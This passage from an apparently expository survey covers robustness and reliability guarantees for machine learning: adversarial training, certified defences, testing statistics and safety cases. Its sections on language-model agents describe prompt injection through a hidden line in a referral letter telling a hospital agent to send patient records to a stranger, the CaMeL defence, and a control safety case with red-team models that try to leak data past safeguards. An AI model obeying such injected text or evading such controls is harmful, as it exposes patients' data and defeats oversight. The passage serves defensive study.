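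Differential privacy is also harder to apply to hospital records, because DP-SGD protects one training example at a time and a patient may have several. If Anna has five records and $\varepsilon$ is 2 for each, then by the standard argument her guarantee as a person is only $\varepsilon=10$, and $\delta$ grows as well. To protect patients, the hospital would have to group each patient's records before clipping, so that the limit $C$ applied to all of Anna's records together.

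## Tested and certified defences against adversarial examples

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn from a model, but other attackers want the model to make a mistake. An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person may see no difference, yet the model gives the wrong answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. A good score on ordinary test images is therefore weak evidence that a model can withstand them.

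Some defences are evaluated with tests, which measure how often known attacks succeed. Others come with a certificate, a proof that no change below a given size alters the model's answer for a particular input. Both need a measure of size. The $\ell_\infty$ size of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $\ell_2$ size of 1 is enough to turn one black pixel white or to change 1,000 pixels by about 0.03 each.

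### Adversarial training

The most successful tested defence is adversarial training, which looks for weights $w$ that keep the loss $L$ low even after the worst change $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,y;w)\Big].$$

Nobody can compute the inner maximum, or worst-case loss, exactly for a large network. The training program searches for a harmful change and trains on the one it finds, so the true worst-case loss may be higher than the loss from that change. The method has a formal objective but no guarantee, and developers judge it by the attacks it withstands.

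Tests of this kind have often misled researchers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on an effect that made them look secure but that stronger evaluation overcame. Adapted tests later exposed weaknesses in heuristic privacy defences in a similar way. Adversarial training has proved more reliable. In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues write that after nearly a decade of work, only its robustness results have held up.

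That record resembles the case for AES, the encryption standard people trust without a proof of security. But adversarially trained networks still give many wrong answers under known attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected results for 186 of them from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same set of attacks on every model. On CIFAR-10, the most robust network correctly classified 93.6 per cent of ordinary images and 75.3 per cent of images attacked with changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value. The averages over 98 networks were 87.5 and 53.4 per cent.

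Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel found that adversarially trained networks scored on average 7.6 points lower on ordinary CIFAR-10 images than undefended networks of the same or a similar design, and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. More computation may not remove the errors that remain under attack. Brau and colleagues cite a network that reached 74 per cent accuracy under attack after training on 300 million generated images. The trend fitted to such results levels off at about 90 per cent, and reaching that level would take roughly a billion times as much computation.

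### A proof from random noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to obtain a certificate for any classifier $f$ that copes well with noise. The smoothed classifier $g$ adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input, and returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give to the noisy copy. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Then no change with an $\ell_2$ size below

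$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

alters the answer of $g$. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability $p$. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R=0.25\times2.56=0.64$.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and 90 per cent of the cloud gets label A. An attacker who changes the image moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the two labels and the attacker moves the cloud straight towards it. Since 10 per cent of the cloud is already on the far side, the boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 0.64. Moving the cloud that far puts its centre on the boundary, and label A loses its majority. Cohen and colleagues proved that every other arrangement is at least as safe, and that nobody can certify a larger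 radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone.

The theorem holds however $f$ works, so developers can improve $f$ without losing the certificate. Many now put a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that the denoised images can differ noticeably from the clean ones the classifier learned from. This covariate shift lowers $p_A$ and shrinks the radius, but the certificate stays valid. In conformal prediction, by contrast, a covariate shift can invalidate the guarantee.

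Smoothing has two main drawbacks. More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, accuracy on unaltered images was 67 per cent with $\sigma=0.25$ and 44 per cent with $\sigma=1$. The developer also has to estimate the probabilities by running $f$ on many noisy copies, so there is a small chance that a certificate is wrong. Suppose the developer accepts a one in 1,000 chance of this, and all of 1,000 copies get label A. The developer can then conclude only that $p_A\ge0.993$, which gives a radius of 1.23 with $\sigma=0.5$. If 100,000 copies all get label A, the radius is still only 1.91.

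### Certificates from a single calculation

Another kind of certificate limits how fast a network's scores can change. A network has a Lipschitz constant of $L$ if a change of size $s$ in the input moves its list of scores by at most $Ls$. If the gap between the two highest scores is $M$, no change with an $\ell_2$ size below

$$\frac{M}{L\sqrt2}$$

alters the answer. With $L=1$ and scores of 2.0 and 1.5, the radius is 0.35. The certificate takes one run of the network and involves no sampling.

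Building an accurate network with a small, known $L$ is difficult. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a gap of 10.2 on one image, but changing the image by about 0.07 reduced the gap to zero. A network built to have $L=1$ had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) extended this approach to networks with one to two billion weights. The table compares accuracy under attack with certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and certifies at the given radius. All accuracy figures are percentages.

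| Defence | Images | Size of change | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under change | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, most robust (Bunzel) | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.3 | Attacks |
| Adversarial training, average of 20 (Bunzel) | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 91.8 | 76.4 | Attacks |
| Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.14 | 92.7 | 81.7 | Proof |
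| Same network | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.42 | 92.7 | 55.8 | Proof |
| Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 | Proof |
| Smoothing, 2019 (Cohen and colleagues) | ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 1 | 57 | 37 | Proof, with a small chance of error |

On CIFAR-10, the certified network is nearly as accurate on ordinary images as the best adversarially trained one. The gap is larger on altered images. At a radius of 0.42, its certified accuracy is about 20 points below the average accuracy of adversarially trained networks at the slightly larger radius of 0.5. Part of that difference may come from undiscovered attacks that would lower the adversarially trained networks' accuracy, and part may come from images on which the certified network is robust but the proof is too loose to establish it.

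The ImageNet results are much worse. The Lipschitz network has a proof of robustness, but it misclassifies more than half of the ordinary images. The smoothed classifier from 2019 did better at the same radius, but it needs many runs for each prediction.

### Changes that a certificate does not cover

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. If a hospital's network confidently misreads a scan, the certificate guarantees the same wrong diagnosis for every similar scan.

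The certified radius can also exclude changes that people would consider trivial. Adding 8/255, about 3 per cent, to every value in a CIFAR-10 image makes a change with an $\ell_2$ size of $\sqrt{3072}\times8/255=1.74$, four times the largest certified radius in the table for those images. For an ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 by 224 pixels, the same brightening has a size of about 12, compared with a certified radius of 1. The network may well classify the brighter images correctly, but the proof does not guarantee that it will.

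Tested defences have the same limitation. Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench*, a catalogue copy of the leaderboard's software guide, reports that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 74 per cent of images with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks managed between 22 and 39 per cent. Adversarial training did help on average across many kinds of corruption, so the fog result shows only that it can lower accuracy under particular changes.

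Software errors can also make a certificate wrong. The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one certification program that found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.4 per cent of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although at least that share of the images had adversarial examples within that radius. A common shortcut, estimating the Lipschitz constant from below, also produces false certificates. If the true constant is 2 and the program stops at an estimate of 1, every radius it reports is twice as large as the theorem allows.

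### The Bayesian robustness theorem

Some researchers hoped that Bayesian networks would resist attack without any special training. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, proved a result of this kind. Many attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how to change an image so that the loss rises fastest. The theorem states that, in an idealised limit, this gradient averages to zero over the posterior:

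$$\mathbb E_{p(w\mid D)}\big[\nabla_x L(x,w)\big]=0$$

for almost every input $x$ of the kind the data contain. The proof has three steps:

1. With unlimited data and a large enough network, training brings the loss to zero on every realistic input. The loss then cannot change as one realistic image turns into another, so any remaining gradient must point towards unrealistic images.
2. For any network with such a gradient, another set of weights gives the same answers on realistic images and has the opposite gradient.
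3. If the prior is uninformative, both sets of weights have the same posterior probability, so their gradients cancel.

The harm that the HMC network's free weights did on pixelated images was also in unrealistic directions. Carbone and colleagues expected free weights to protect the network in these directions, because an attacker would have no direction to follow.

They stated openly that the theorem requires unlimited data, a network that fits the data perfectly, the exact posterior and an uninformative prior. They still expected considerable protection in practice, and suggested that high accuracy might be a good sign of it. Their experimental results seemed to support this, with reported accuracy under attack on MNIST of 97 per cent for HMC and 94 per cent for variational inference.

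Feng and colleagues found errors in the evaluation code that had made the attacks far too weak. Correcting the errors lowered accuracy to 2.2 per cent for HMC and 0.1 per cent for variational inference. They also trained new networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3 | 0.6 | 92.3 | 6.7 |
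| Variational inference | 99.2 | 0.6 | 92.6 | 5.5 |
| Ordinary network | 99.3 | 1.1 | 92.3 | 8.0 |

Feng and colleagues dispute the evidence that the theorem applies to real networks, not the theorem itself. The theorem assumes a perfect fit on unlimited data, and this is the condition that most clearly failed. The HMC network they re-evaluated got 4 per cent of ordinary test digits wrong, so its loss on realistic images was not zero and the first step of the proof fails. A poor approximation of the posterior is a less likely explanation for the lack of robustness, because even HMC, the closest approximation, withstood the attacks no better than an ordinary network in the new tests. However, nobody has tested the conditions one at a time. The suggestion that high accuracy would indicate robustness also failed, because the new HMC network classified 99.3 per cent of ordinary digits correctly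 but was not robust.

Even in the limit, the theorem guarantees less than a certificate does, because a zero average gradient describes the prediction only very close to the image, while a certificate covers every change up to its radius. Suppose two equally probable networks both give the correct digit a probability of 0.95, and a change to the image raises one network's logit and lowers the other's at the same rate. The average gradient is zero, but if the change is large enough to move the logits by 6 in each direction, the probabilities become almost 1 and 0.05, and their average falls to 0.52.

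An attacked Bayesian network could still be useful if its uncertainty gave a warning. Feng and colleagues tested this by mixing MNIST digits with pictures of clothing, then letting the networks reject the inputs they were most uncertain about. On their measure, random rejection scores 50 and the worst possible score is 12.5. All the Bayesian methods scored about 84 before an attack. After an attack on the clothing pictures, HMC scored 47, slightly worse than random rejection, and the approximations scored between 15 and 20.

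### Malicious instructions to language-model agents

Certification has made little progress with language models. Their attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text, have no finite Lipschitz constant in their standard form. These models are built on a type of network called a transformer, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of image classifiers. The size of a change is also a poor measure of danger in text, since an attacker can add whole sentences.

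In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document, web page or e-mail that an agent will read. For example, a hospital's agent might read a referral letter to book an appointment and find a line telling it to send patient records to a stranger. A common defence is to train models to recognise or ignore such lines. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that training and defensive prompts give no formal guarantee and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them.

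CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, restricts what the injected text can affect. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A privileged language model sees the user's request but not the letter. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and operates the tools, such as e-mail and the appointment book.
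3. A quarantined language model reads the letter and extracts the values the plan needs, such as a date. It has no access to tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and checks these labels against a security policy before every use of a tool.

Separating the two models prevents the letter from adding a step to the plan, but the letter could still supply a false e-mail address for a step already in the plan. The labels guard against this by letting a policy forbid sending patient records to an address that came from an untrusted letter.

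Like randomised smoothing, CaMeL puts a simple mechanism around a network, and nobody needs to understand the network for the guarantee to hold. The guarantee depends on the interpreter and the policy, which people can inspect, and would hold even if the quarantined model followed every malicious instruction. But it covers only the flows of information that the policy forbids. If the letter gives a false date of birth and the policy lets the agent copy it into the appointment book, CaMeL will not stop the error.

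*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that use tools, with comparable performance on the tasks. CaMeL still makes agents less useful. An agent that must settle its plan before reading the letter cannot simply follow a request such as "do whatever the referring doctor asks", because the steps depend on text that the privileged model may not see. Strict policies can also block legitimate actions, such as replying to a new address that a doctor gave in a letter. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that this loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code, though better planning would not help where the right plan depends on the untrusted text.

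## What tests can establish and what a proof adds

A developer who wants to deploy CaMeL needs to know how often it will fail on tasks outside AgentDojo. If the test tasks are a fair sample of the tasks in use, the developer can estimate this rate with elementary probability.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability $p$, independently of the other trials. It then passes $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, every $p$ that would have made such a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The largest remaining value satisfies

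$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n.$$

This is the rule of three. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the tester can say that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and ten failures raise it to about $17/n$. A benchmark of 10,000 items, such as the CIFAR-10 test set, therefore cannot support a claim that a system's failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, even if the system makes no errors on it.

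Equal benchmark scores mean even less when failures are rare. Suppose a heuristic fails once in 10,000 cases and a principled method once in a million. On a 10,000-item test, both methods will finish without a failure about 36 per cent of the time. The tester will then report equal scores, even though the failure rates differ by a factor of 100.

The rule also assumes that the trials are random draws from the cases the system will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress this condition and add that nobody knows how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. As with conformal prediction, even a small shift between test and use can add more to the bound than the failure rate itself. If the two distributions differ by a total variation distance of 0.01, the bound after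 10,000 clean trials rises from 0.0003 to 0.0103, and more testing on the old data will not lower it much. The assumption fails completely if an attacker chooses the inputs, or if a model recognises tests and behaves differently during them.

### One failure in a billion

The best-known target for safety-critical software comes from civil aviation, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This target is less extreme than it may sound. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a system only just met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

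By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), worked through a similar target, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for one failure with one unit on test, and 114 years with 10,000 units.

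Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the required testing enough. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours from before the fix are weaker evidence of reliability. Retraining a neural network is a more drastic change than most software fixes, since it can alter every weight.

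Faster computers have helped. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and noted that simulators now allow far more testing. The main doubts then concern the simulator and the program that decides whether each output is correct, so even a very large test relies on assumptions that someone must justify.

Another hope was to have several teams write the same program and use the majority output. Butler and Finelli show the appeal with three versions that each fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, far more failures coincided than independence would allow. Failures can coincide because some inputs are hard for every team. If two versions each fail on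 a random tenth of the hardest 1 per cent of inputs and on nothing else, each fails on one input in 1,000. Both fail together on one in 10,000, compared with one in a million if their failures were independent.

The same caution applies to deep ensembles. Because the members share their training data and the difficulty of the task, a developer cannot multiply the error rates of five members to get the ensemble's error rate.

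### Equal scores and different networks

A test result also applies only to the particular network tested. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on held-out data. This does no harm if the networks also behave alike in use. To check whether they do, the researchers trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from about 300 million images. The table shows percentage accuracy, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

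| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

On pixelated images, a ResNet-50 one standard deviation above the mean gets 22.1 per cent right, compared with 17.3 per cent for one that is one standard deviation below. The developer could not have identified the better model from accuracy on ordinary images, which had no clear correlation with accuracy on any of the corruptions.

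D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a system that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random start of the last training stage. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth type. The ten versions also varied more in how well they detected the disease on the fifth type. Only 287 test images came from that type, but a statistical check suggested that the small sample did not explain the extra variation.

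A hospital that retrains its network with a new seed therefore needs to test it again. An ensemble reduces the effect of the seed by averaging over networks trained with different seeds. It also makes that effect easy to measure, because anyone who has trained five members can compare their scores on images from the new camera, if some of those images have labels.

### When ordinary accuracy does predict shifted accuracy

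Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) reported a more encouraging result in *Accuracy on the Line*. They compared a wide range of models on several natural shifts, including newly collected versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images from later years and wildlife camera pictures from new places. After a standard rescaling, accuracy on shifted data rose in a straight line with accuracy on familiar data, the same relation that Abe and colleagues used to judge ensembles. Where this relation holds, a developer can improve performance under shift by improving the benchmark score.

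The two findings are compatible. Miller and colleagues tested models that ranged from poor to excellent, and a line can fit such a wide range very well even when individual models lie a few points above or below it. D'Amour and colleagues compared networks with the same ordinary accuracy, so only that scatter remained. The scatter also depends on the kind of shift. The ResNet-50 networks in D'Amour and colleagues' study varied by just 0.2 points on ObjectNet, while Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions and for tissue slides from a new hospital.

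A later paper, *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney and colleagues, 2023), describes stronger exceptions, in which the models that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data. The HMC network is another exception, since it beat the deep ensemble on ordinary images but lost to it on corrupted ones. Salaudeen and colleagues' criticism of domain generalisation benchmarks also applies, because a close fit to the line may only mean that the shifted data contain no reversed correlations.

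The line therefore predicts average accuracy well under shifts like those researchers have already measured. For a new kind of shift, they have to collect labelled data to check whether the line holds. Even a perfect line would predict only average accuracy, which gives little information about failures that occur once in a million cases.

### Adding belief in a proof to clean tests

If a tester cannot run billions of trials, some of the confidence in a system has to come from something other than testing. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) showed how to combine failure-free tests with a belief, perhaps supported by a proof, that the system has no relevant faults.

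Let $\theta$ be the probability, before testing, that the system contains no fault that could cause the failures in question. If it does contain one, it fails at some unknown rate $q$ per trial. A fault-free system is certain to pass $n$ trials, and a faulty one passes them with probability $(1-q)^n$. By Bayes' rule, the expected failure rate after $n$ clean trials is then at most

$$\max_{0\le q\le1}\;\frac{(1-\theta)\,q\,(1-q)^n}{\theta+(1-\theta)(1-q)^n}.$$

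We take the maximum because nobody knows $q$. A high failure rate would almost certainly have shown up in the tests, and a very low one does little harm, so the worst case lies in between. For $\theta=0.5$ and 1,000 trials, the worst case is at $q$ of about 0.0013. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that the worst case is a single value of $q$, so spreading the belief over many possible rates cannot give a higher figure. An assessor needs to defend only $\theta$, not a whole prior distribution.

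| $\theta$ | Expected failure rate after 1,000 clean trials, at most | After 10,000, at most | Chance of passing as many trials again, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.00011 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0.00028 | 0.000028 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 0.00004 | 0.000004 | 97% |
| 0.99 | 0.000004 | 0.0000004 | 99.7% |

For comparison, the rule of three gives 0.003 after 1,000 clean trials, although that is a 95 per cent upper limit and not an expected rate. The last column shows the benefit more directly. Littlewood and Strigini calculated in 1993 that an observer with no prior opinion should give a system that has run without failure only an even chance of running as long again without one. A $\theta$ of 0.9 raises that chance to at least 97 per cent. The chance that the system never fails is at least $\theta$, and no finite amount of testing can give this kind of assurance by itself.

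Under the same formula, a tester with $\theta=0.9$ still needs about 39 million clean trials to reach an expected failure rate of one in a billion. With only 1,000 clean trials, a proof would have to bring the probability of a relevant fault below about three in a million for the same expected rate.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, used this reasoning to explain how aviation manages without billions of test hours. The software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for level D, the least critical level they list. Most of these objectives involve analyzing the requirements and the code, and meeting them does not measure a failure rate. Rushby and colleagues suggest that the additional objectives raise $\theta$. Flight tests then give enough confidence to operate a small fleet for six months,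 and if no failures occur, that record supports operating a larger fleet for the next six. They offered this as a theory for researchers to test. The approach depends on society accepting the risk of the early months, which would be harder to justify for a system whose first failure could be catastrophic.

For most neural networks, $\theta$ is zero if "failure" means a wrong answer, because they already make mistakes on ordinary test data. It can be well above zero for a narrower property, such as CaMeL's interpreter never sending data anywhere the policy forbids.

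### What the probability has to cover

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini gave two reasons to be cautious about setting $\theta$ close to 1, even when a computer has checked the proof. First, the proof may contain an error, in which case the true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high. Second, the proof is about a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They expected better techniques to reduce the first problem but not the second.

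Suppose an assessor puts the chance of an error at 0.1 per cent for the proof and its tools, 2 per cent for the assumptions about the environment and 5 per cent for the specification, which states what the system must do. Then $\theta$ is at least 92.9 per cent, and the expected failure rate after 1,000 clean trials is at most 0.000027. Removing all doubt about the proof and its tools would raise $\theta$ to at least 93 per cent and leave the bound on the failure rate almost unchanged. Halving the doubt about the specification would cut that bound by about a third.

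Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use a 2005 incident to show that a system can be unsafe even when every piece of its software meets its written requirements. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks supplying them were empty. Two computers managed the fuel, and whichever rated healthier in self-checks was supposed to send the commands. Both had known faults, and the healthier one's fault was that it could not send commands, so nothing pumped fuel to the engines. A proof that the code met its requirements would not have prevented the emergency.

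Nobody has good statistics for estimating $\theta$. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that engineers do not record how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. The errors that auditors found in differential privacy libraries are a small start on such a record. Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for simple, carefully verified software.

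### A simple checker beside a complex system

Even a modest $\theta$ can be very useful if it applies to a backup component. Littlewood and Rushby's example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, far too many for anyone to claim it is free of faults. The other is much simpler and uses no software.

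Call the main system A and the simple one B. Let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails when the reactor needs to shut down, and $p_B$ the probability that B has any relevant fault. If both systems fail, then A has failed and B has a fault, so

$$P(\text{both fail})\;\le\;p_A\times p_B.$$

Multiplying is valid here, although it was not for the 27 programs, because whether B has a fault is settled when the engineers build it and does not depend on how hard today's emergency is. With $p_A$ at 1 in 1,000 and $p_B$ at 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000. But both values must be known, and doubts about them can be related. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term for causes that would defeat both systems, such as a shared mistake about what counts as an emergency. If that term is also 1 in 100,000, the total doubles to 2 in 100,000.

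This supports a division of labour, also found in CaMeL and in the guardrails of Bengio and colleagues, in which a heuristic does the difficult work and a much simpler checker with a formal justification limits the damage. The argument is weaker if the checker is itself a large neural network, because then nobody can be very confident that it has no faults. The checker can also do harm by stepping in when nothing is wrong. At a power station that means an expensive shutdown, and in the toy experiment on Bayesian guardrails it meant blocking almost every action.

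### Safety cases

Developers who must convince a regulator increasingly combine tests, proofs and engineering judgement in a safety case. They break the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims, give evidence for each, such as a proof or test results, and explain why the smaller claims together support the main one.

Standards differ in how much testing and proof they require. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-critical electronics. The standard highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates. Its other requirements are mostly good practices, and Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that in 2011 its users still did not agree on what following them shows about a system's reliability.

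The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives theory a larger role. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, it tells applicants to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and provide quantifiable generalisation bounds. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the gap between a network's error on known data and its error on new data from the same conditions.

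Theory alone gives poor bounds of this kind for large networks. The simplest one counts every network that training could have produced. A network with one million weights of 32 bits each has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and limiting the gap to 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence would take about 1.1 billion training examples:

$$n=\frac{\ln(2^{32{,}000{,}000})+\ln 20}{2\times0.1^2}\approx1.1\times10^9.$$

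If the developer instead tests the finished network on data it has never seen, only one network is involved, so the first term disappears and 150 examples are enough. Researchers have sharper theoretical bounds, but an ordinary held-out test is hard to improve on while the network keeps seeing the same kind of data. The theory EASA's applicants need most is about conditions their test data missed.

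Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and outside colleagues have sketched safety cases for advanced AI. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI agent inside a company will not leak secret data. It relies mainly on tests in which a red team, a group playing the attacker, builds models that try to get the data past the company's safeguards. The case also has to show that the red team tried hard enough, that the safeguards work as well in use as in the tests, and that the developer has extrapolated cautiously. Without further assumptions, the rule of three limits how low a leak probability such tests could establish.

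*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) needs much more theory. In debate, one AI system points out flaws in another's answers and a judge decides who is right. The sketch rests on four claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

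Tests can address the first claim, but the second needs a theoretical argument that honesty is the best strategy in the game and some guarantee that training explores enough strategies to find it. Buhl and colleagues list these as open research problems. Their fourth claim makes the theoretical argument easier to make, because if no single lie can do serious damage, it is enough to argue that the agent is honest in most cases.

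### Proofs written by AI

Formal proofs about software used to take too much work for most developers. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) forecast that AI would change this, partly because a mistake in an AI's proof does no harm. A small program called a proof checker rejects every invalid proof, and the AI has to try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) supports his claim. Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification, had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). No person could read that much, but a proof checker can check the proofs instead.

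The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that repeatedly feeds software unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. This testing is effective but can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, since even six bytes can take 281 trillion values. The new proofs cover all inputs under 64 megabytes for 239 of the project's test entry points, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports. An attacker therefore gains nothing by searching for an unusual input within that limit. Claude also found bugs during this work that had gone undetected for years.

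The proofs still have the two weaknesses that Littlewood and Strigini described. They assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, and a real device may differ from that model. They also establish only that the program will not crash, corrupt memory or fail one of its built-in checks, so a library for medical images could meet all these conditions and still decode an image incorrectly.

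In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but the calculation of $\theta$ above supports their argument. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technology but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for very different things.

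Some properties are also hard to state in certain formal languages. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, makes this point about TLA+, a language for describing how a system may change from one state to the next. A TLA+ property, such as "at most one traffic light is ever green", is true or false of a single sequence of states. Differential privacy does not fit this form because it compares the probabilities of results on two different datasets, though other formal languages can express it.

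In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected to proposals for guaranteed safe AI on the grounds that nobody has models or measurements of the physical world precise enough to rule out the harms people fear most. Making proofs easier to produce does not answer this objection, but it does help with the ordinary software around a network, such as CaMeL's interpreter, the noise calculation in private training, or the program that computes a robustness certificate. Earlier audits of such software found the kind of coding errors that a proof can exclude.

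A hospital can state formally that its agent must never send patient records to an address outside an approved list, but it has no comparable definition of a correct diagnosis. The closest substitute is agreement with doctors' labels on past scans, which the hospital can measure only by testing.
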